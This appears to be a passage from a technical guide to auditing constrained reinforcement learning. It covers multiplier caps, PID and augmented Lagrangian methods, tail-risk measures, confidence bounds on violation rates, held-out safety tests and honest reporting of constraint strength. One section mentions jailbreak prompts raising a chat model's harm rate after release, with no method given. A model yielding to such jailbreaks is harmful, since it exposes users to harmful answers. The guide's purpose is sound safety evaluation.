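For each task, they trained policies at 25 fixed weights, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.1 to 10, and plotted return against cost. They then trained at each of two cost limits with three kinds of multiplier: one fixed at the λ* estimated from the sweep, one with the ordinary update and one with a PID controller. These 31 settings per task, run on eight tasks with ten seeds each, required 2,480 runs of 35 million steps.

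| Task | λ* at limit 25 | λ* at the other limit |
|---|---|---|
| Circle | 0.80 | 1.07 (limit 10) |
| Goal | 2.31 | 4.67 (limit 10) |
| Button | 4.33 | 7.95 (limit 10) |
| Push | 0.73 | 2.24 (limit 10) |
| Hopper | 1.11 | 0.07 (limit 400) |
| Walker2d | 1.19 | 0.53 (limit 400) |
| HalfCheetah | 1.70 | 0.79 (limit 400) |
| Ant | 1.28 | 0.61 (limit 400) |

(The value of 0.07 is below the smallest weight in the sweep, so it is presumably an extrapolation.)

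The table shows why testing at one limit per task is misleading. Suppose a developer caps the multiplier at 5 and tests only at a limit of 25. The cap is above λ* on all eight tasks, so it looks safe. At a limit of 10, the same cap is barely high enough for the goal task and much too low for the button task.

These values apply only to programs that scale the cost gradient to the size of the reward gradient, like the one Spoor and colleagues used. In such a program, the reward-scaling test works only if the auditor applies the factor after the cost gradient has been scaled.

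The most striking contrast was on the goal task with a limit of 10, where the ordinary update ended at an average cost of 9.06 and the PID controller ended at 27.47. The chosen coefficients are a simpler explanation for this gap than the idea that PID control softens the constraint.

With coefficients of only 0.0001, a steady excess of 17.5 raises λ from 1 to about 4.1 over the whole run, short of the 4.67 the task requires. At the same excess, the ordinary update, with its step size of 0.035, would raise λ from 1 to 4.67 in about 6 updates in its plain form, or about 105 with Adam.

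Other developers use much larger coefficients. FSRL's default is 500 times as large for the current excess and 5 times as large for the accumulated excess. Stooke and colleagues used coefficients for the current excess that were at least 100 times as large, even if their scaling of costs by a tenth also applied to the controller. In an earlier version of the study, Spoor and colleagues acknowledged testing only one set of PID coefficients. The result therefore compares two tunings more than two methods. A longer run, or a plot showing whether λ was still rising at the end, would help settle the matter.

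A limit can be too tight for comparing methods' rewards but still useful for testing enforcement. Li and colleagues set the same limit of 20 on six tasks and found that every method's reward fell to nearly zero on two of them. They concluded that the limit made the methods impossible to tell apart. That is true of the rewards, but the costs still differed. On those two tasks, a Lagrangian method with access to the true cost ended between 18 and 20, while a rival method, PPO-BT, ended between 25 and 29.

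### Look behind the average

A method can pass all five tests and still produce dangerous models, because most of these tests compare an average cost with a limit. The average can hide violations at particular times or in particular runs or episodes.

In an earlier version of their study, Spoor and colleagues measured how often agents exceeded the limit of 25 after first reaching it. On the circle task, agents trained with the ordinary update were over the limit 44.7 percent of the time, compared with 17.3 percent for those trained with the PID controller, although the two methods' best returns were almost the same. On the push task, the figures were 20.8 and 2.2 percent. A developer who stops training at an arbitrary moment could easily save a model while it is over the limit.

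An average over seeds can also hide failed runs, so the auditor should count how many runs broke the limit. Even ten clean runs are weak evidence about the training method. If 26 percent of runs broke the limit, ten runs in a row would still be clean about 5 percent of the time.

Within a single model, the concern is the worst episodes. Jung, Cho and colleagues (2022), in *Quantile Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with a car that can take two routes. A limit on average cost favours the route with the lower average, even though it has more very high-cost trips. They therefore limit the probability that an episode's cost exceeds a threshold, which is equivalent to limiting a quantile, the value that a stated share of episodes stays below.

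Suppose the quantity a constraint limits is 0 in 98 percent of a policy's episodes and 500 in the other 2 percent. The average is 10, which is within a limit of 25. The 95th percentile is 0, because fewer than 5 percent of episodes are disasters, but the 99th percentile is 500. An auditor who uses a quantile therefore has to choose it based on what rate of disasters would be tolerable.

Conditional value at risk, the average of the worst 5 percent of episodes, is 200 here, so it detects the disasters without that choice. It is never lower than the matching quantile, so limiting it is stricter. Jung and colleagues prefer the quantile for controlling the probability of an accident, and conditional value at risk when the size of the losses matters, as it does to an insurer.

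Both measures should come from recorded episodes where possible. Jung and colleagues criticize an earlier method that fits a bell curve to the costs, because the real distribution can have a heavier tail. In this example, a bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation would put the 99th percentile at 173 instead of 500. However, recorded episodes can leave little data in the tail, since the worst 5 percent of 100 episodes is only five episodes.

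### Put a bound on rare violations

When a test finds no violations, the upper bound it can place on the violation rate depends on the number of trials. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no violations in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a rate of 1 percent and 300 trials, that chance is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9 percent. Zero violations in 300 trials therefore support only the claim that the rate is below about 1 percent, with 95 percent confidence. The upper bound at this confidence level is approximately 3/n.

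| Claim, at 95% confidence | Trials needed with no violations | Trials needed with one violation |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | 300 | 470 |
| Below 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,740 |
| Below 0.01% | 30,000 | 47,400 |

A system that handles a million requests a day could still produce nearly 10,000 violations daily after passing the 300-trial test.

The calculation requires independent trials. Three hundred steps from one episode don't count as 300 trials, because each step depends on the one before. Prompts reworded from a few originals aren't independent either. In the worst case, 300 prompts based on 30 originals carry only as much information as 30 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 1 percent to 9.5 percent.

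Repeating tests until one passes also invalidates the bound. Suppose a developer tests ten models, each with a true violation rate of 1 percent, on 300 fresh trials each. The chance that at least one model shows no violations is about 40 percent. Splitting the permitted 5 percent error equally across the ten tests restores the guarantee, but each test then needs about 530 trials without a violation.

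### Test the finished model on held-out data

Seldonian algorithms build this kind of test into training. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) describes versions that guarantee a stated level of performance with probability at least 1 − δ, where the user chooses both δ and the level. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025), the paper behind HC-RLHF, sets out the usual structure:

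1. Split the data into one part for training and another for the safety test.
2. Use only the first part to choose a candidate model.
3. Use the second part to calculate a high-confidence upper bound on the candidate's unsafe behaviour.
4. Release the candidate if the bound is within the limit, and otherwise return "No Solution Found".

Suppose the limit is a harm rate of 2 percent, δ is 0.05 and the safety test uses 1,000 responses. The candidate passes if at most 12 responses are harmful, a measured rate of 1.2 percent. A model with a true rate of 2 percent or more has less than a 5 percent chance of passing. But a model with a true rate of 1.5 percent, which is within the limit, would pass only about a quarter of the time, so the developer needs either more data or a safer candidate.

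A model's reward doesn't affect whether it passes the safety test. A developer could train the candidate with a fixed penalty that fails every scaling test, and multiplying the reward by ten might then make "No Solution Found" much more common, but an unsafe model would still have at most a 5 percent chance of passing. The held-out test enforces the limit even when training doesn't, but only if the developer accepts the result. Adjusting the model and testing it again on the same data would bring back the problem of repeated tests.

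The confidence bound has to suit the data. Some methods, which the 2017 paper calls quasi-Seldonian, use approximations. The earlier policy, with a cost of 500 in 2 percent of episodes, has a true average cost of 10, so it should fail if the average limit is 5. But in 13 percent of tests with 100 episodes, every recorded cost is 0. A bound based on the sample's mean and standard deviation is then also 0, and the policy passes. The test's real error rate is therefore at least 13 percent, although its stated δ is 5 percent.

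*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) also points out that a Seldonian algorithm can certify the model it returns but can't control a model that someone else has already trained. A company that buys a finished model can still run the held-out test on it, but can only accept or reject the model.

Even a correct test can fail to predict what happens in use, because its bound applies only to inputs like those in the test data. Suppose a chat model gives harmful answers to 0.5 percent of ordinary prompts and 20 percent of jailbreak attempts. If 1 percent of the test prompts are jailbreaks, the overall rate is about 0.7 percent, and the model meets a limit of 1 percent. If 10 percent of prompts are jailbreaks after release, the rate is 2.45 percent, although the model hasn't changed. Such a shift is likely because attackers look for prompts that work and reuse them. An agent's own actions can also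 take it into situations that the test never covered.

Testing each kind of input separately makes this risk visible, but each kind needs enough trials. A test set of 1,000 prompts with 1 percent jailbreaks contains only ten jailbreaks. If two succeed, the true success rate could be as high as 51 percent at the same confidence level. With several hundred jailbreak attempts, the developer could estimate that rate much more precisely and calculate the overall harm rate for any mix of prompts. These results would still not cover a new type of attack.

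## Repair the method or report the weaker claim

A developer whose method fails one of these tests can change the method until the limit holds, or keep the method and say that the training uses a penalty. Ramirez and colleagues would first decide whether the limit is a requirement or a preference. For a preference, such as the length of a chat model's answers, correcting the description is enough. For a requirement, an accurate description is necessary but doesn't by itself make the model fit to use.

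The right repair depends on what went wrong:

| What the tests found | Repair | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| λ stuck at a cap that is too low | Raise the cap above a computed bound | Larger overshoots |
| Oscillation, which the cap was hiding | Add proportional and derivative terms | More coefficients to tune |
| Training that moves away from the constrained solution | Use an augmented Lagrangian | A penalty weight to choose |
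| A safe average with some dangerous states | Learn a multiplier for each state | Another network to train |
| Some checkpoints over the limit | Release only one that passes a held-out test | Fresh data, and possibly no release |
| A limit that no policy can meet | Revise the limit openly | A weaker requirement |

If the constraint is a known function of each action or output, a safety filter or a constrained output layer may be a better choice than any of these.

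### Raise the cap above a bound

If a cost-only run shows that the limit can be met, the simplest repair for a saturated multiplier is to raise its cap above a bound on λ*, converted to the program's units. In the toy problem, which minimizes (x − 3)² subject to x ≤ 1, raising the cap from 2 to 9 moves the solution from x = 2 to x = 1.

A higher cap allows a larger overshoot. In the earlier example of a slow-learning model, a cap of 5 let x drop to 0.5 once the model responded. A cap of 9 would let it drop to −1.5.

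*Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) keeps a cap on the multiplier but calculates the multiplier afresh from each batch. For a fixed policy, the multiplier that exactly solves the Lagrangian problem jumps from 0 to the cap when cost crosses the limit. The method adds a term, λ²/2β, that makes this response gradual, and a larger β makes it steeper.

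They also prove a bound on the remaining violation. Suppose a safe policy has slack σ and earns Δ less than the best policy with no constraint. If the cap is at least Δ/σ, the violation is at most Δ/(βσ). With Δ = 50, σ = 5 and β = 100, a cap of 10 limits the violation to at most 0.1. Lowering the cap to 5 raises the bound to 5.

Raising β makes the violation smaller, but the proof that training converges requires β to be small, because a steep response can make the policy and multiplier oscillate. The bound on lost reward also grows with β. Both proofs cover only policies stored as tables, so for a neural network the formula can guide the choice of cap but doesn't replace measuring the cost.

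### Steady the multiplier with proportional and derivative terms

Since developers often add a cap to prevent overshoot, removing the cap may require another way to control it. The PID controller of Stooke and colleagues sets the multiplier to:

λ = max(0, K_P × current excess + K_I × accumulated excess + K_D × latest increase in cost)

An ordinary Lagrangian update uses only the accumulated excess. The two runs below show what the proportional term, K_P, adds when the toy model learns gradually, so that each update moves x a fifth of the way towards its best value for the current λ. In both runs, K_I is 2 and K_D is 0.

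| Update | x with K_P = 0 | λ with K_P = 0 | x with K_P = 4 | λ with K_P = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.60 | 4.0 | 1.80 | 12.0 |
| 2 | 1.96 | 7.2 | 1.16 | 8.8 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 9.6 | 0.78 | 5.2 |
| 6 | 0.04 | 7.4 | 0.84 | 4.0 |
| 9 | 0.62 | 2.2 | 0.96 | 3.8 |
| 13 | 1.45 | 2.6 | 1.00 | 4.0 |

Without the proportional term, λ keeps rising until x is below the limit. x then falls to 0.04, λ drops too far, and x goes back over the limit by 0.45. With the proportional term, λ starts high and falls as soon as x improves, so x dips only to 0.78 and later exceeds the limit by less than 0.01. The constraint stays hard because λ still includes the accumulated excess.

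In the steadier run, λ briefly reaches 12, three times the required value λ*, so a cap just above λ* would cut off part of the correction. Developers who switch to OmniSafe's PID multiplier should check its cap, because the code still limits the multiplier to 1 or to `penalty_max` under most settings.

In four Safety Gym environments, Stooke and colleagues found that adding a proportional term reduced total violation during training across a wide range of K_I values. The advantage disappeared for K_I above about 0.1, where accumulation alone was fast enough.

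Later results are less favourable. *Saute RL* (2022) reports no significant difference between PID and ordinary Lagrangian training, even after considerable tuning. In one task, where a car drives to a goal, the PID version averaged a cost of 13.7, compared with 16.7 for the ordinary version. But its 99th-percentile cost was 83, versus 64 for the ordinary version and 68 for an agent with no constraint. Estimates of such rare outcomes are noisy, but a developer who looked only at the average would have missed possibly higher costs in the worst episodes.

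The violation rate can also depend heavily on tuning. In *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026), changing K_D from 1 to 0.001 raised the violation rate on a pushing task from 51 to 99.8 percent. On a button-pressing task, the rate was above 99 percent at all three values tested, so tuning K_D alone didn't repair the method there. *Safety-Gymnasium* warns that too large a K_D makes the multiplier overreact to noise in the cost, and too small a K_D can make it respond too slowly.

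*Model-based Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Separated Proportional-Integral Lagrangian* limits overshoot by pausing accumulation during large violations, but the pause can become permanent when rewards are larger. Slowing accumulation instead of stopping it avoids this. In the earlier example with ten times the reward, accumulating at a tenth of the normal speed would have reduced the excess to 1.5 after about 50 updates, and normal accumulation would then have resumed.

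### Use an augmented Lagrangian

The augmented Lagrangian combines a multiplier with a quadratic penalty. In the toy problem, the program minimizes:

(x − 3)² + (1/2c) · [max(0, λ + c(x − 1))² − λ²]

Here c is the weight of the quadratic penalty. When x exceeds the limit, the added term equals λ(x − 1) + (c/2)(x − 1)², which is the ordinary Lagrangian term plus a charge for the square of the violation. After finding the best x, the program updates the multiplier:

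λ ← max(0, λ + c(x − 1))

Setting the slope in x to zero gives an excess of (4 − λ)/(2 + c). With c = 8 and the multiplier λ starting at 0, the first excess is 4/10 = 0.4, so λ rises by 8 × 0.4 = 3.2. The next excess is (4 − 3.2)/10 = 0.08, so λ rises by another 8 × 0.08 = 0.64.

| Update | x | Excess | λ after the update | Excess with 10 times the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 0.4 | 3.2 | 1.43 |
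| 2 | 1.08 | 0.08 | 3.84 | 1.02 |
| 3 | 1.016 | 0.016 | 3.968 | 0.73 |

A quadratic penalty of weight 8 alone would leave x at 1.4 permanently. With the same weight, the augmented Lagrangian brings x to less than 0.01 above the limit on the fourth round, because λ takes over from the penalty in holding x there. With ten times the reward, it needs 16 rounds but still converges to the limit.

A cap on λ would undo this. With λ capped at 2, x would settle at 1.2, or at 2.36 if the reward were ten times as large. The quadratic term makes these violations smaller than they would be under an ordinary capped Lagrangian, but they still depend on the reward.

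The quadratic term also helps in non-convex problems. In the cosine problem, which minimizes cos x subject to sin x ≤ 0.5, an ordinary Lagrangian has no minimum at the constrained solution, π/6, even when λ has the right value, so gradient descent moves away from it. The quadratic term adds upward curvature there. A weight above 1.54 on this term makes π/6 a local minimum, and a weight above 4.62 makes it the lowest point in the whole range.

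Ramirez and colleagues used a proportional-integral controller with no explicit quadratic term and recovered the correct solution to this problem at all eight limits they tried, from 0.1 to 0.8. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien (2025) explain why this works in *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise*. The controller adds a multiple of the latest change in the violation to λ, which has the same effect on the model's next gradient step as a quadratic penalty with that multiple as its weight. The two methods can follow exactly the same path for equality constraints, and although their paths can differ for limits such as x ≤ 1, they can settle at the same solutions under standard assumptions.

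The equivalence holds only if the model takes a single gradient step between multiplier updates. A controller leaves λ fixed after that step, so any further steps before the next update minimize the ordinary Lagrangian. PPO usually takes many steps on each batch, so a developer using PPO can't rely on this result and should consider adding the quadratic term explicitly.

Raising the weight c damps oscillations and lets training settle at more of the valid solutions, but a very large weight makes the objective much steeper in some directions than in others, which slows training. Nobody knows the best value in advance, so Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien suggest borrowing schedules from augmented Lagrangian methods, such as raising the weight whenever violations stop shrinking.

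Constrained training can take only slightly more computing time than training with a fixed penalty. In two small experiments, Ramirez and colleagues found that it took 1.6 and 5.2 percent longer per run.

### Learn a multiplier for each state

A single multiplier applies the same weight in every state, so it can make an agent too cautious in safe states and not cautious enough in dangerous ones. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* introduces ALaM, which trains a neural network to output a separate multiplier for each state.

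Earlier methods trained such networks by gradient ascent, raising the multiplier wherever the policy was unsafe. This distorts the size of each update. Suppose the network computes the multiplier as a single parameter times a feature of the state. A step that raises the multiplier by 0.01 in a state where the feature is 1 would raise it by 1 in a state where the feature is 10, even if both states exceed the safety limit by the same amount. An update for one state also changes the multipliers of others, because states share parameters.

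ALaM first calculates the multiplier that an augmented Lagrangian update would give each sampled state:

target = max(0, λ(s) + ρF(s))

F(s) is the expected discounted number of future violations from state s, and ρ is the weight on the quadratic penalty. The network then trains to match these targets. If violations remain too large, the program raises ρ by 1 percent at a time, up to 5.

Across eight simulated tasks with five random seeds each, ALaM had the best overall balance of reward and cost, and it oscillated less than a multiplier network trained by gradient ascent. Replacing the matching step with gradient ascent made training less stable and worsened the results, which suggests the matching step accounts for part of the improvement. A PID version of the same base algorithm was also steadier than an ordinary Lagrangian, but often earned less reward.

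These results don't show that every state was safe. The overall comparison rescales costs within each task, so it ranks the methods without showing whether they met the limit. The experiments replace the original limit of F(s) ≤ 0 with 0.1 to avoid excessive caution. At a cost of 1 per violation, that allows a 10 percent chance of an immediate violation, or a certain violation about 230 steps later. The convergence proof assumes that reward is concave and F convex in the policy, which is generally false for neural networks. ALaM is a reasonable way to repair a penalty that is too uniform, but a developer still has to measure violations state by state.

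### Release only a checkpoint that passes a held-out test

An oscillating run can produce good checkpoints between bad ones. The developer can save many checkpoints, choose the one with the lowest measured harm rate on a selection set, and test it once on fresh data. The fresh test is essential because the lowest measurement may be low partly by chance. Suppose 20 checkpoints all have a true harm rate of 2 percent, and the developer measures each on 500 prompts. The lowest measured rate will be about 0.9 percent on average, so the chosen checkpoint would usually appear to meet a limit of 1 percent.

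A candidate trained exactly to the limit will usually fail. Suppose the test uses 1,000 responses whose costs have a standard deviation of 4. The 95 percent upper bound is then about 0.21 above the measured average, and a candidate whose true average is exactly at the limit passes 5 percent of the time. A candidate needs a true average about 0.42 below the limit to pass 95 percent of the time.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* introduces HC-RLHF, which builds this margin into training. It limits the average cost plus a multiple of the standard deviation and sets the multiple according to the confidence level and the size of the safety test. It also enlarges the margin, because repeated evaluation on the training data makes a candidate look safer than it is.

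The developer also needs a plan for a failed test. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* suggests returning to a baseline model, but doesn't assume that the baseline meets the limit. A company that falls back on last year's model therefore has to test that model too. The paper also notes that an algorithm could satisfy the safety guarantee by always returning "No Solution Found". Developers should therefore report both how often their method produces a usable model and how often it produces a safe one.

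### When no model can meet the limit

Before relaxing a limit, a developer should find out whether the limit is the problem. *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) identifies two causes of infeasibility, an imperfectly trained policy and a badly designed constraint. Its example is a car learning to brake in an emergency. In one version, increasing training from 50 to 10,000 steps largely solved the problem. In another, the constraint covered too few future steps, so the car could satisfy it until it was too late to stop. Extending the constraint to cover more steps solved that. Relaxing the limit would have been wrong in both cases.

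Multipliers for individual states can help locate the problem. *Feasible Actor-Critic* used a threshold of 2 in its experiments, above which it treated a multiplier as infinite and the state as infeasible. The predicted cost alone couldn't identify these states, because it can also be too high in a state where a better policy would be safe. A developer who uses such a threshold has to set any cap on the multipliers well above it, or they could never cross it.

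If the limit is unattainable, the developer can look for the smallest possible violation. *The Augmented Lagrangian Method Can Approximately Solve Convex Optimization* (2021) examines this use of augmented Lagrangians for convex problems. In the toy problem with ten times the reward, suppose the task prevents x from going below 2. With c = 8, x goes from 2.43 to 2.02 and then to 2, while λ keeps rising. The ordinary multiplier capped at 5 left x at 2.75.

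The developer then has to decide whether a violation of that size is acceptable. If it isn't, the system shouldn't be used for the task. If it is, the developer should set a new limit, with some slack above the lowest achievable cost, and train again. The record should give both limits and the evidence that no lower cost was attainable, and name the person who approved the change. For the toy problem it might read, "The original limit was 1. The lowest cost we achieved was 2, so we raised the limit to 2.2 before final training." Leaving the limit at 1 and capping the multiplier would produce a similar model, but readers would think the original requirement still applied.

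### A reporting form

The form below covers the settings and results that determine how strong a constraint was. Its entries describe an invented project in which a simulated delivery robot earns reward for speed and must limit its contact with obstacles.

| Item | Entry for the invented run |
|---|---|
| Constrained quantity | Average number of steps in contact with an obstacle, per 1,000-step episode |
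| Distribution | Randomly generated warehouse layouts, with actions sampled from the policy |
| Limit | 25, unchanged throughout training |
| Lowest cost achieved | 5, in a run that minimized contact alone |
| Cap | 10 in the code, equivalent to about 5 units of reward per contact step |
| Bound on λ* | 14, using a reward of 60 for the cost-only policy and 340 with no constraint |
| Schedules | Constant learning rates; 500 multiplier updates with a step size of 0.01; no warm-up, decay or resets |
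| Normalization | Reward and cost advantages each divided by their own standard deviation, with a late-training ratio σ_R/σ_C of 0.5; raw cost used to update λ |
| Trajectory of λ | Started at 0 and reached the cap by about update 60 in most runs |
| Saturation | 76 percent of updates in the last tenth of training, across all runs |
| Final cost by seed | 24, 24, 31, 32, 33, 34, 35, 36, 37 and 44, with a mean of 33 |
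| Checkpoint selected for release | One of the two with a cost of 24 |
| Held-out test | 1,000 new episodes; mean 24.0, with a 95 percent upper bound of 25.9 |
| Tail | 99th percentile 180; average of the worst 5 percent of episodes 140 |
| Reward-scaling test | Mean cost of 33, 47 and 71 with the reward multiplied by 1, 2 and 5 after normalization |
| Strongest supported claim | A penalty reduced average contact from 90 steps to 33. Training did not enforce the limit of 25 |

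The developer can also use the entries to repair the method. The cost-only run shows that the limit is attainable, and the bound on λ* is (340 − 60)/(25 − 5) = 14. The current cap is only 5 in those units, so the developer should raise it above 14, which means above 28 in the code while the normalization ratio stays at 0.5. Because the bound assumes a convex problem and the ratio can change, the new method needs new runs and a separate form.

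The selected checkpoint averaged 24 contact steps in the held-out test, but the upper bound is 25.9, so the true average could still be above the limit. Running more episodes might settle that question, if the developer fixes their number in advance. It wouldn't change the tail, where the worst 1 percent of episodes have at least 180 contact steps. The form includes that figure because a person has to decide whether it is tolerable.

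Most of the entries come from configuration files and existing logs. Testing two extra reward scales with ten seeds each takes 20 more training runs, which may be too many for a large model. A developer who skips that test should write "not tested" and avoid claiming that the limit holds regardless of reward.

### What existing documentation covers

Researchers already report some of this information. The machine-learning reproducibility checklist by Joelle Pineau and colleagues covers hyperparameters, the number of runs and the variation between them. A completed checklist for the robot would include the cap of 10 and the spread of final costs, but it could omit the share of updates at the cap. Without that figure, a reader couldn't tell whether the cap had affected the result.

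Model cards, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019, are short documents that accompany a trained model and cover its intended uses, evaluation data, performance across groups and known limitations. System cards, which AI companies publish with major models, typically add the results of safety evaluations. Both are good places to report the held-out result and the tail. Neither format has a standard entry for how training enforced a safety limit, so a company could publish a detailed card and still describe a penalty as a constraint.

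The form would therefore work best as an appendix to a paper or system card, with the strongest supported claim copied into the main text. For the robot, an overclaim might be "Our constrained training guarantees that the robot stays within its contact limit." An accurate version would be "We penalized contact above 25 steps per episode. The penalty reached its maximum weight, and eight of ten runs ended over the limit."

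A company can also overclaim about a true constraint by describing it as broader than it is. Suppose a company trains a chat model with a free multiplier, keeps the average harm score within its limit, and writes: "The model is constrained to give harmless answers." If reviewers found 12 harmful answers in a fresh test of 1,000, the company could write instead: "Training kept the average score from our harm model within its limit. In a separate test, reviewers judged 1.2 percent of answers harmful, so we are 95 percent confident that the rate on similar prompts is below 2 percent."
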